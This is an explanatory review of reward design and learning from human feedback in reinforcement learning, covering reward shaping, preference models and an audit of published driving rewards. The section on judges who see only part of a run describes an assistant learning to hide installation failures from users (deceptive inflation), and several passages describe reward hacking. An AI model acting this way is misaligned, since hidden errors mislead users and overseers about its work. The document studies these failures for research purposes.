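# Human feedback and reward functions as ways to steer and reproduce reinforcement learning

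## What a reward function, a comparison and a correction tell a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical score, called the reward. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robots and simulated cars, and to tune the answers of chatbots. An engineer can write a formula for the reward in advance, or people can watch the agent and pick the better of two attempts, call an attempt good or bad, or correct it. Learning from these reactions is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The practical questions are which approach lets people change an agent's behaviour predictably and which lets other people repeat the result.

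Both use the same machinery, which Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out in its standard form. At every step the agent is in a state, for instance a robot's position and speed. It takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and a reward function returns a number. The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run:

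return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 1, a reward counts the same whenever it comes. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest average return.

Taylor (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, objects to the usual picture of an agent that learns on its own, because people choose the states, actions and reward and decide whether to deploy the trained agent. On this view, a written reward function is also human input, given once before learning starts.

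### One robot, four instructions

Suppose a delivery robot has to carry a parcel from a door to a table, and a fragile vase stands beside the straight line between them. The direct route takes 10 seconds and knocks the vase over one time in ten. A wide route takes 14 seconds and never touches it. (All the numbers here are invented.)

An engineer might write a weighted sum that gives 20 points for delivery and subtracts 1 for every second and 30 if the vase breaks. The direct route takes 10 seconds and has a one-in-ten risk of breaking the vase, so without discounting it earns 20 − 10 − 3 = 7 on average. The wide route takes 14 seconds and earns 20 − 14 = 6. A robot that learns this task perfectly will therefore take the direct route. If the penalty for breaking the vase is 50, the direct route earns only 5 and the robot takes the wide one. The tipping point is a penalty of 40, which the engineer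 can't read off the formula because it depends on the extra time and the risk in that particular room. On a slippery floor where the risk is one in five, the tipping point falls to 20 and the original penalty of 30 would have been enough. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 per second, and a vase that falls in the fifth second if it falls at all, the original room's tipping point rises to about 59, so a penalty of 50 is no longer enough. An engineer who does not know these figures tries a penalty, watches the robot and tries another. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) found this practice to be widespread in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*.

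The formula assigns a reward to every possible run, including runs that nobody has imagined. Anything the engineer forgot to include counts for zero, so this robot loses no reward for scraping the skirting board.

The other three instructions are forms of feedback. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) classifies feedback by its intent (to evaluate, instruct or describe) and by whether it concerns one piece of behaviour alone or relative to another.

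A comparison ranks one run against another. Suppose the robot's owner watches run A, which takes 10 seconds and spends three of them within a hand's breadth of the vase, and run B, which takes 14 seconds and keeps clear. She prefers B, but the engineer's formula gives A 10 points and B only 6. Changing the breakage penalty can't fix this, because neither run breaks anything. The formula needs another term for seconds spent near the vase. With that term, her answer means that three seconds near the vase are worse than four seconds of delay, so each second near the vase is worse than 1⅓ seconds of delay. This answer sets no upper limit. If she then prefers a 12-second run with one second near the vase to run B, that second is less bad than two seconds of delay. Together, the two answers place the ratio between 1⅓ and 2.

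The agent can't tell from the comparison why she chose as she did, though. Perhaps run B was quieter. Kaufmann and colleagues consider comparisons easier to give than ratings and less prone to inconsistency, but each answer carries little information, and a learner can attribute the preference to a feature that just happened to differ between the runs.

A rating of "good" or "bad" evaluates a run on its own, without showing which of the fourteen seconds earned the rating or what standard the person applied. An owner who says "good" in the morning because the robot reached the table at all may say "bad" to the same run in the evening, when the robot can do better. Kaufmann and colleagues describe two early methods that make different assumptions about this standard. TAMER treats the rating as an estimate of how good the action is if the agent behaves optimally from then on. COACH treats it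 as an estimate of how much better the action is than what the agent currently does. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey of robot teaching, considers interpretations like COACH's closer to how human feedback changes during training.

"Wider round the vase" is a directional correction. It singles out what to change and which way, and gives no amount. Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Human Directional Corrections*, make the idea precise. The person has an unstated cost J in mind, a weighted sum of features with unknown weights. A correction *a* is valid if it points in a direction that lowers that cost:

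⟨−∇J, *a*⟩ > 0

Here −∇J is the direction in which the cost falls fastest from the robot's present motion, and the angle brackets are the dot product. The condition therefore holds for any correction within 90 degrees of that direction, which is half of all possible corrections.

A correction that specifies a size leaves less room for error than one that gives only a direction. Suppose the owner wants a clearance of 50 centimetres and dislikes too much clearance as much as too little. When the robot passes at 10 centimetres, any outward push of less than 80 centimetres helps, but when it passes at 45, a push of more than 10 makes things worse. "Wider" is right in both cases, but it does not specify how much wider, how many seconds the detour is worth, or whether the chair needs the same clearance. It also depends on features that someone has already chosen. Jin and colleagues fix the features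 in advance and learn only their weights, so a robot with no feature for clearance has no weight to adjust.

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, define a correction as a change that turns a stretch of behaviour into a better one. This lets them treat a correction as a comparison that the corrected version wins, and fit corrections and comparisons with the same loss function. A one-word correction such as "wider" can't be used this way until someone decides how wide the corrected version should be. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that, for weighted-sum rewards, comparisons leave less doubt about the weights than corrections do, because a correction only relates two runs from the same starting state while a comparison can relate any two. The proof covers all the answers a person could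 ever give, which is far more than she could convey in ten minutes.

People can also correct a robot by acting. In an intervention, the owner briefly takes the controls and then hands them back. The robot never finishes its own run, so the learner has to guess how it would have continued. Some algorithms copy what the person did, while others record only that the person intervened and count the behaviour before that as bad. Several robot-learning methods treat a push on the robot as evidence of the reward the person has in mind, and *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) adds the option of changing the scene, for example by moving the vase.

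### Rewards, metrics and shaping

The owner may judge the robot by the share of parcels that arrive within a minute with the vase intact, rather than by the points it earns. That share is the task metric, and it may differ from the reward function the robot trains on. Knox and colleagues recommend that the two agree wherever possible, because even a perfect learning algorithm is only as good as the measure it optimises.

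A reward function tends to diverge from the outcome it should measure for a practical reason. A robot that starts with random movements may need thousands of attempts before it first reaches the table, and until then a reward for delivery teaches it nothing. So engineers add rewards for intermediate behaviour, such as moving towards the table or keeping clear of the vase. Adding rewards that speed up learning but do not measure the outcome is called reward shaping. Knox and colleagues summarize the textbook advice against it as "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them."

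If the designer adds 2 points for every second the robot spends more than a metre from the vase, and ends each run at delivery or after 60 seconds, a robot that stands still at the door earns 60 points, while delivery by the wide route earns at most 34. Standing still is then an example of reward hacking, which means earning high reward through behaviour that nobody wanted. Taylor mentions a simulated bicycle that rode in circles and a boat that went round a reward loop without completing its task. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the same problem on the road, where a bonus for staying near the lane centre helps a car quickly learn to keep to its lane but, combined with safety rewards, can leave it crawling behind the vehicle in front. Some kinds of shaping have been proven to leave the best policies unchanged, provided the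 designer keeps the extra term separate from the true reward.

The correction "wider round the vase" also looks suspect under the rule about outcomes, because it advises the agent how to drive. The learning algorithm can use it as advice or as evidence about the outcomes the owner values, depending on where it applies the correction.

### Two routes into the agent

Researchers usually use human feedback to train a reward model, which is a reward function that an algorithm learns from human judgements and usually stores in a neural network. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a repeating process in which a program picks pairs of runs from the agent's recent behaviour and a person says which is better. Training adjusts the network until preferred runs tend to get higher returns, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the network's output. The new policy then produces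 new runs for a person to compare. Researchers can test the reward model on its own, and the agent can practise on any number of runs that no person has seen. But the agent is again maximising a reward function, so reward hacking is still possible, and the agent can exploit errors in the network or in the judgements behind it.

Feedback can also change the policy directly, without first being turned into a reward function. The correction "wider" then makes the robot more likely to swing outwards at that spot. Kaufmann and colleagues report that researchers rarely used this method for a long time, until work on language models revived it. The method produces no reward function that people could inspect or use on a different robot.

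Written and learned rewards are often combined. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) has people work out which measurable outcomes matter, build a weighted sum from a selection of them, and use comparisons to set the weights, as the owner did above with her ratio between 1⅓ and 2. A result that favours comparisons may therefore favour a written formula with better weights.

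### Steerability, reproducibility and opacity

Such an agent's steerability is how reliably a small amount of human input produces the intended change in behaviour without unwanted changes. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) splits failure into two parts. The paper studies language models that rewrite text, but the same measures apply to the robot if each aspect of its behaviour is placed on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, the owner asks for 0.3 more clearance and no change of speed, and the robot gives her 0.2 more clearance and drives 0.15 slower. Miscalibration is the error along the direction she asked for, as a share of the change she requested, which is 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33. The side effect is the change at right angles to her request, as a share of the length of the total change, which is 0.15/0.25, or 0.6. A test of clearance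 alone would show a partial success and miss the slowdown.

Other researchers use different measures. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (2025), people see a generative model's output and try to make the model produce it again, and other people rate how close they came. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) scores methods for steering language models on their intended effect and, separately, on damage to language quality, general ability and safety. In work with robots, Jin and colleagues measured success rates, the number of corrections and the trials wasted early on. There is no standard measure and no way to convert one of these into another, so each result on steering has to be judged by what its own experiment measured.

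Reproducibility has three senses. Researchers can rerun the code to see whether the robot again goes round the vase, reuse the reward in another learning context (a different algorithm, different settings or a different room), or repeat the feedback procedure with other people, who may care less about the vase. Success in one sense is little evidence of success in the others. Metz and colleagues used simulated feedback in their 2025 experiments partly to ensure reproducibility. A program with access to the true reward and to expert policies stood in for the human. Such a simulated teacher makes the experiment easy to rerun, but it cannot show whether feedback from a second group of people would have led the robot to learn the same behaviour.

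A reward function can also be opaque in more than one way. Its consequences may be hard to see even when the function is public, as with the penalty of 50 before someone worked out the tipping point. Or its designers may never have published it in full. Knox and colleagues treat a missing description of the reward function, the discount factor, the length of a time step or the conditions that end a run as a warning sign. In the vase example, a reader who knows every weight but has to guess the discount factor γ cannot tell which way the robot will go. Publication solves only this second problem. Even if designers release every parameter of a reward model's network, those parameters are harder to read than three weights.

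One claim is that hand-designed rewards are opaque and hard to reproduce. The vase example makes this easy to believe, but its numbers are invented, so they aren't evidence about working engineers. The claim also supports human feedback only if learned rewards do better. The other claim is that directional human feedback steers better. That depends on what it is compared with. Jin and colleagues claim an advantage over other robot-learning methods, chiefly ones in which corrections have a magnitude. That advantage doesn't establish that "wider" steers better than a penalty of 50.

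## Theory: what rewards and human comparisons can determine

Researchers can use proofs to answer some questions about steering and reproducing an agent, such as which changes to a reward function leave the best policy unchanged, and how much of a reward function anyone could recover from unlimited data on people's choices.

### Bonuses that cancel out

The delivery robot stood still at the door because it collected 2 points for every second it spent more than a metre from the vase. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a kind of bonus that can't cause this. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential. A move from state *s* to state *s′* then earns an extra

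F = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

where γ is the discount factor. Moving to a state of higher potential earns points, and moving back costs them again. Over a run through the states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] = γ³Φ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₀)

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains. This term depends only on where the run starts, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the best.

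Suppose the potential is 2 when the robot is more than a metre from the vase, and 0 when it is closer or when the run has ended. Without discounting, standing at the door for 60 seconds earns −60 − 2 = −62 and the wide route earns 6 − 2 = 4, so the robot has no reason to wait.

The zero potential at the end is easy to overlook. If the table instead had a potential of 10 and γ were 0.9 per second, a 10-second run would have about 3.5 points left over and a 14-second run about 2.3, which would favour the quicker route. Rebuilding such a reward therefore requires knowing how the designer treated final states.

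In the original bicycle experiment, the agent was rewarded for riding towards the goal but not penalised for riding away, and it circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* reduce this problem to a few positions on a line, where each move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. If each move towards the goal also earns a 3-point bonus, a step forward is worth 2 points and a step back −1. Going forward and back then earns 1 point every time, so without discounting the bicycle earns more by repeating this loop forever than by finishing. If the bonus is instead the change in a potential, with values of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the line, a step back loses 4 points and the loop loses 2, the same as with no bonus.

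Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any bonus without this form will change the best policy in some environment. A designer who uses such a bonus therefore has to rely on facts about their particular environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result to all changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in a given task.

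This helps reproducibility, because a bonus built from potentials stays harmless when someone moves it to a different building. How much the bonus speeds up learning depends on the potential. Klassen points out that the ideal potential of a state is the best return the agent can get from there, and a designer who knew that would hardly need to train the agent, so in practice designers guess. In a grid world where moves succeeded 80 per cent of the time, Ng and colleagues used the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

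### The best reward to train on depends on the learner

A guarantee about the best policy matters less if the agent never finds that policy. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treat reward design as a search problem that includes the learner. They fix an agent A, a range of environments and a measure of success over the agent's whole life, which they call fitness and which does the job of a task metric. The best reward function for that agent is

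*r\**(A) = the *r* that maximises the average fitness of A's history when A learns from *r*

Their test world is a 6-by-6 grid that walls divide into four rooms, with food in one corner and water in another. The corners change from one life to the next, and each life lasts 75,000 steps. Eating prevents hunger for a single step, and a thirsty agent can't eat. Fitness goes up by 1 for every step the agent isn't hungry, whether or not it is thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions with a standard learning algorithm. Each function assigns one number to every combination of hunger and thirst.

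The obvious reward function, which rewards not being hungry and gives zero otherwise, did very poorly. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being only hungry, 1.0 for being only thirsty and 0.5 for being neither. Every reward function that beat the best of those based on fitness alone gave the hungry agent an extra penalty for thirst. The ideal extra penalty was 0.04, and only a narrow range around it helped. Some reward functions that encouraged the agent more strongly to avoid thirst led it to drink enough but eat too little.

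Singh and colleagues suspect that the obvious reward failed because of a detail of the algorithm. The learner's value estimates start near zero for every action, so a small negative reward lowers the estimates for actions it has tried below those for actions it hasn't, which leads it to explore. A reward of zero does not have this effect. If that is right, a learner with different initial estimates would need different reward values.

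This is in tension with the advice from Knox and colleagues that the reward should agree with the task metric wherever possible. Their advice suits a learner that finds the best policy, but a weaker learner can score better on the metric when the reward departs from it. The thirst charge is not a potential-based bonus, since it builds up with every thirsty step. A designer who uses such a reward gives up the guarantee and ties the reward to one learner. Anyone who copies those four numbers into another algorithm, or into a building where water is always nearby, can't be sure they are still a good choice. The same is true of a reward model learned from comparisons, because the definition covers any reward function, however it was produced.

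### When a proxy reward is safe to optimise

Most rewards are stand-ins, or proxies, for what people want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when improving an agent on a proxy could make it worse on the true reward. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the average returns under the two reward functions. In words, some switch of policy raises the score on the proxy and lowers the true one.

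The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. Rounding can also make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, giving 1 point for each is unhackable. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen, while the owner would prefer the kitchen.

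The safe proxies stop being safe once the robot can act at random. With the proxy that ignores the kitchen, a robot that cleans only the attic, and does so six times in ten, averages 0.6 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic five times in ten averages 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward. The proxy therefore ranks the first robot higher, although the second has the higher true reward.

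Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent can choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. This is because a policy's average return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. Small changes in the action probabilities can move these frequencies in every possible direction, so if the two sets of weights differ in direction, some small change raises one sum and lowers the other. The same is true if we consider only policies that score nearly as high as possible, or only policies that are almost deterministic. But if the agent chooses from a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking.

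The theorem covers both written and learned rewards. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and they recommend using them to train a policy in a controlled setting and then checking that policy before deploying it. They also call their definition "arguably too strict." Under it, a dishwashing robot's reward counts as hackable because the robot could in principle leave the plates dirty and solve climate change, which is not a practical concern. A hackable reward might never lead to hacking. The proofs also assume a finite number of states and actions.

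*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a reference policy, and it is hackable only if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. Suppose breaking a vase should lose the robot 50 points, but the engineer's formula subtracts only 30, so the robot learns to take the direct route, which has a true return of 5. This is hacking if the robot used to take the wide route, worth 6, but an improvement if it used to wander about for 18 seconds, worth 2. Skalse and colleagues would call the formula hackable in both cases. The looser definition seems closer to the practical concern of someone trying to steer an existing agent, although it doesn't measure how much better the agent could have been.

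### From choices to numbers

Learning a reward from comparisons requires an assumption about how a person's choice depends on it. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, write as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G_A − G_B)))

G_A and G_B are the returns of the two runs, and β measures how consistent the judge is. At β = 1, a run with a return of 3 beats a run with a return of 2 with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73 per cent. At β = 10 the better run wins almost every time, and at β = 0.1 it wins about 52 per cent of the time. Doubling all the returns and halving β leaves every probability unchanged, so comparisons alone can't distinguish strong preferences from a consistent judge.

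Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. The loss for one comparison is

loss = −ln P(the run the person chose)

and the algorithm adds this up over all the answers. If the model currently gives the runs returns of 3 and 2 and the person picks the higher-scoring one, the loss is 0.31. If she picks the other, it is 1.31, and the correction to the model is almost three times as strong. The formula assumes that people compare returns, though they may instead judge how far each run falls short of the best available behaviour, a quantity called regret.

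Lang and colleagues restate a result by Skalse and others about what such choices can reveal. If the judge sees everything and follows the model with a known β, and if the learner knows the choice probabilities for every pair of possible runs, then those probabilities fix the return of every run up to one added constant. With runs of a fixed length, this determines the best policy. It doesn't determine the reward at each step, so two reward models that differ by a potential-based bonus can imply the same behaviour but look different to someone who inspects them step by step.

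Comparisons of equal-length clips also cannot detect a constant added to the reward at every step. If two clips last 10 seconds each and the reward model adds 2 points per second, both returns rise by 20 and the difference between them stays the same. The constant affects behavior when runs can differ in length. The extra 2 points per second would make the delivery robot stand still at the door, as the engineer's badly chosen bonus did. This bonus comes from the reward model's error, and more equal-length comparisons would not remove it.

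### How much one answer is worth

A choice between two runs has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information. Identifying one of the 3,240 reward functions that Singh and colleagues searched would therefore take at least twelve choices, even if each carried a full bit. If a judge picks the better run 73 per cent of the time, each choice gives only about 0.16 bits of information about which run is better. An engineer who sets a penalty of 37.5 is far more precise, but the precision is useful only if she had grounds for choosing that number.

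Some inconsistency in the judge is useful. Suppose the vase's owner never makes a mistake. She prefers a clean run by the direct route, worth 10 points, to the wide route, worth 6, and prefers the wide route to a run that breaks the vase. She gives these answers whether breaking the vase loses 30 points or 50. Yet the direct route is better on average if the loss is 30, and the wide route is better if it is 50. Her answers give only the order of the outcomes, but a robot that takes risks also needs the size of the differences between them.

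A less reliable owner's choices would reveal the size of the penalty for breakage. At β = 0.1, she would mistakenly prefer the broken-vase run to the wide route about 7 per cent of the time if the penalty is 30, and about 1 per cent of the time if it is 50. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model in effect estimates the strength of a preference from how often people contradict it.

### Reducing comparisons to rewards

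Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) prove in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that, under certain assumptions, learning from comparisons is only slightly harder than learning from rewards. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They place an interface between the person and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The interface keeps one fixed run for reference and a set of candidate reward functions that fit the person's answers so far. When the algorithm needs the reward of a new run, the interface checks whether the candidates all give roughly the same difference in reward between that run and the reference run. If they do, it returns that difference without asking the person.

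If the candidate reward functions disagree, the interface asks the person to make the same comparison many times and estimates the difference in return from the proportion of answers. If 73 of 100 answers favour the new run, the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1 gives a difference of about 1, give or take roughly 0.2. The interface then discards the candidates that don't fit this estimate. The algorithm needs no more practice runs than it would with a written reward, and the number of questions depends on how complicated the reward might be, not on how long the agent trains.

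The proof assumes that the true reward is among the candidates and that the learner knows the link function, which turns a difference in return into a probability of choosing one option over the other. The link must also have a slope of at least α over the whole range of differences. The bound on the number of questions grows with 1/α². For the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 and a difference of 46 points, as between the wide route and a vase worth 50, the slope is around 10⁻²⁰, so the bound is not useful in practice unless the returns are much closer together. Wang and colleagues show that without these assumptions about the link, the best policy can be impossible to determine. This can happen when the link is unknown, even if only two links are possible, and when the judge never errs.

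The method treats a hundred answers to the same question as independent draws, but an owner who has just said she prefers the wide route will probably say so again. Asking a hundred different people would avoid this repetition, but they may not share the same reward function.

People's preferences can also be circular. If an owner prefers run A to run B, B to C and C to A, no reward function fits, because A's return would have to exceed itself. Wang and colleagues instead replace the best policy with the von Neumann winner, an often randomised policy that people prefer at least half the time when comparing it with any other policy. If the three preferences in the circle are equally strong, the winner picks each run a third of the time. An algorithm can find it by training two copies of the agent against each other, with the person's preference deciding which wins. This works without a consistent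 reward, but an owner who asked for one good route might be surprised to get a policy that chooses among several at random.

*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) does not require the link function to be known. It assumes only that better runs are more likely to win, that the link treats the two sides symmetrically, and that it is smooth with a nonzero slope at zero. The algorithm changes the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction, collects batches of runs from the old and new versions, and gets a judgment of which batch is better on average. It takes a majority vote over many such pairs, then moves the policy in the direction of the change if the new version won and in the opposite direction if it lost. Like a directional correction, the vote indicates which way to move but not how far.

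The method gets round the impossibility result by comparing batches. If each batch holds 100 deliveries, the direct route saves 400 seconds and breaks about ten vases. An owner who chooses between the two batches weighs the risk herself, so the algorithm doesn't have to infer how bad one breakage is. But Zhang and Ying concede that people may not add up a large batch accurately and would rather judge small ones, which leave a larger error. Their proof also guarantees only a policy that small changes no longer improve, which may not be the best policy.

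### Judges who see only part of a run

All the results so far assume that people judge what actually happened, but Lang and colleagues study people who judge only what they saw. In their main example, a software assistant installs a package and the user sees only a log. If the installation fails, the assistant can suppress the error message. A user who sees an empty log then can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried to install the package.

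In an invented example, a user values a visible failure at −5, a hidden failure at −6 and no attempt at 0. She trusts the assistant, so when she finds an empty log she thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that it hid a failure. She therefore values the empty log at 0.1 × −6 = −0.6 and prefers it to an honest error message, which she values at −5. Training on her choices teaches the assistant to hide errors, although hidden errors are what she likes least. Hiding them stops being worthwhile only when she thinks the chance of a hidden failure is at least 83 per cent. More comparisons make this worse, if anything, because they teach the assistant more exactly what looks good to her.

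Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The policy makes people overestimate it more, which raises its score. They also describe the reverse, overjustification, in which an agent gives up real value to stop people from underestimating it. For example, a sceptical user who takes a silent log to mean that nothing happened will train the assistant to produce long logs that she doesn't want to read. Lang and colleagues prove that when each state always produces the same observation, any policy that is optimal for the judge's impressions but not for her true interests must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. The result also covers direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. A reward function that an engineer writes to score the same log could go wrong in the same way, because it would also have to assign a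 single number to an empty log.

An algorithm that knows exactly what the judge believes can do better, but some ambiguity can remain. Suppose a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was ready to suppress errors, and the user considers both equally likely. Raising the value of one by 10 points and lowering the other by 10 changes none of her answers, so no algorithm can use them to distinguish these reward functions. The example with long logs has no such ambiguity, and her answers determine the returns. Lang and colleagues tested four cases with a simulated teacher in which the ordinary method learned a bad policy. The version that knew the teacher's beliefs found the best policy in three of them, though they attributed one of those successes to luck.

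Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, consider it unrealistic that people hold probabilities over every possible sequence of events. They suppose that a person thinks in terms of features, such as "delivered" or "vase broken", and scores a run by adding up the values of the features she believes it has. If she scores a delivery at 6 when she believes the vase is whole and at −24 when she believes it broke, then she values a broken vase at −30, even if she was mistaken about both runs. If her camera never shows the vase and she always assumes it is whole, her value for a broken vase cannot be inferred from her scores. Lang and Forré prove that her feedback determines the returns when her beliefs, across everything she might see, cover all the combinations of features that can occur.

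This might help with steering, because feedback would then reward the behaviour a person believed she saw rather than the behaviour that fooled her. But the proof assumes that someone knows her features and beliefs exactly, and that she gives numerical scores rather than just choices. Lang and Forré relax the first assumption by requiring only a belief model broad enough to contain the true one, and suggest building it from the internal representations of large AI models. They present this proposal as preliminary and have not tested it.

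Lang and colleagues regard the Bradley–Terry model of human choice as an optimistic assumption that is false in practice. Proofs can't establish how far real judges depart from it, or whether they give the same answers a week later, because these are facts about people. The same limit applies to engineers. The theory of potentials has given them a safe way to add bonuses since 1999, but it can't establish how many of them use it, or whether they adjust their penalties until one particular learner behaves as intended. Their published reward functions are the obvious place to look for evidence.

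## Audits of published reward functions and surveys of their designers

Knox and colleagues audited the reward functions in 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to drive cars. Thirteen were all the papers of this kind they could find in leading robotics and machine learning venues, and the other six came from respected venues on driving. They arbitrarily picked ten of the 19 for closer study and wrote to the teams behind them for details missing from the papers.

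Their audit uses eight checks that work on any reward function. Applied to the delivery robot, they would catch faults like these:

| Check | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The robot earns points for every second it spends away from the vase. |
| 2. Wrong order of preference | A run that skims past the vase scores higher than the careful run the owner prefers. |
| 3. Wrong tolerance of risk | A one-in-ten chance of breaking the vase is worth taking to save four seconds. |
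| 4. Learnable loopholes | The trained robot stands at the door and collects points. |
| 5. Missing attributes | Scraping the skirting board costs nothing. |
| 6. Redundant attributes | The robot pays once for breaking the vase and again for the price of a new one. |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | The engineer changes the penalty until this particular robot behaves. |
| 8. Incomplete description | The published formula comes without its discount factor. |

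A reward function that fails any of the first four checks has a fault. Failing any of the last four is only a warning.

### The parked-car test

For the second check, Knox and colleagues chose two trips that almost everyone would rank the same way. In one, a car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked.

Suppose a car earns 1 point per metre on a 1-kilometre trip and loses 100 points for a crash. Crashing halfway earns 500 − 100 = 400 points and staying parked earns 0, so the crash scores higher. A penalty of 1,000 reverses the order, because the crash then earns −500. But on a 3-kilometre trip with the same larger penalty, crashing halfway earns 1,500 − 1,000 = 500 points, which is again more than staying parked.

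Nine of the ten rewards allowed this calculation (in the tenth paper's task, a collision seems impossible). Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return than staying parked. One of the seven comes from the paper that introduced CARLA, an open driving simulator. Its car gains 1 point per metre. On Knox and colleagues' reading, total damage subtracts 0.00002 points, which the car makes up by driving 0.02 millimetres. In another paper, a crash subtracts 1 point, and a car travelling at the right speed gains that much in a tenth of a second.

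One of the seven rewards was for a racing game, which Knox and colleagues say should not have to meet real-world safety standards. Without it, the count is six out of eight. They also had to guess some figures, such as a route length of 1 kilometre where a paper gave too little information. With their other assumptions unchanged, all seven rewards would still favour the crash on a 100-metre route.

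The seven rewards that failed all give points along the way, mostly for speed or distance. Of the two that passed, one gives a point only on arrival and the other only subtracts points, so a car that crashes halfway has collected nothing to offset the penalty. If a designer treated progress as a potential with a value of zero wherever the trip ends, the car would lose its 500 points when it crashed. It would also lose its 1,000 points at the destination, so arriving would need a separate reward.

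Ranking a certain crash below staying parked is a low bar, and the third check raises it. It looks for the success rate p at which driving and parking are equally good:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

With the penalty of 1,000, this becomes 0 = 1,000p − 500(1 − p), so p is one third. Driving has a positive expected reward when more than one trip in three succeeds. At exactly one in three, the car completes one full trip for every two that end in a crash halfway, so it drives 2 kilometres and crashes twice, or 1 kilometre per crash. For this simple reward, the tolerated distance per crash in kilometres is always the penalty divided by 1,000.

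Knox and colleagues made the same calculation for the two rewards that had passed. One allowed a crash every 0.11 kilometres and the other a crash every 1.02 kilometres. They estimated the crash rate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying the rate of police-reported crashes for that age group by 37. The stricter reward allowed about 2,000 times that rate, so none of the nine required safer driving than a drunk teenager's. The invented reward would need a crash penalty of about 2 million points to require even that standard.

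The human figures leave out unreported crashes, but these could hardly explain a 2,000-fold gap. Knox and colleagues published their assumptions, so readers can also check the arithmetic. Their appendix lists a return of −516 for the crash under the more cautious reward, which is correct only if the car hits something at zero speed. Their final result matches −2,342, the return the formula gives at the car's average speed, so −516 seems to be a misprint.

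### Shaping, tuning and missing details

Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used reward shaping, and thought two more arguably did. The papers rewarded cars for overtaking or for keeping their distance from other vehicles, and penalised them for changing lanes or leaving the centre of the lane. Such advice can be wrong in some situations. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that classifying a term as shaping takes judgement, because the papers rarely stated the true reward.

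Of the ten papers studied closely, eight used shaping, and the other two passed the parked-car test. None of the eight described the shaping separately from the true reward or discussed whether it preserved the best policy. Two acknowledged using it, and only the racing-game paper discussed the harm it did. Its cars didn't take the best line round the track, partly because the reward kept them in the middle.

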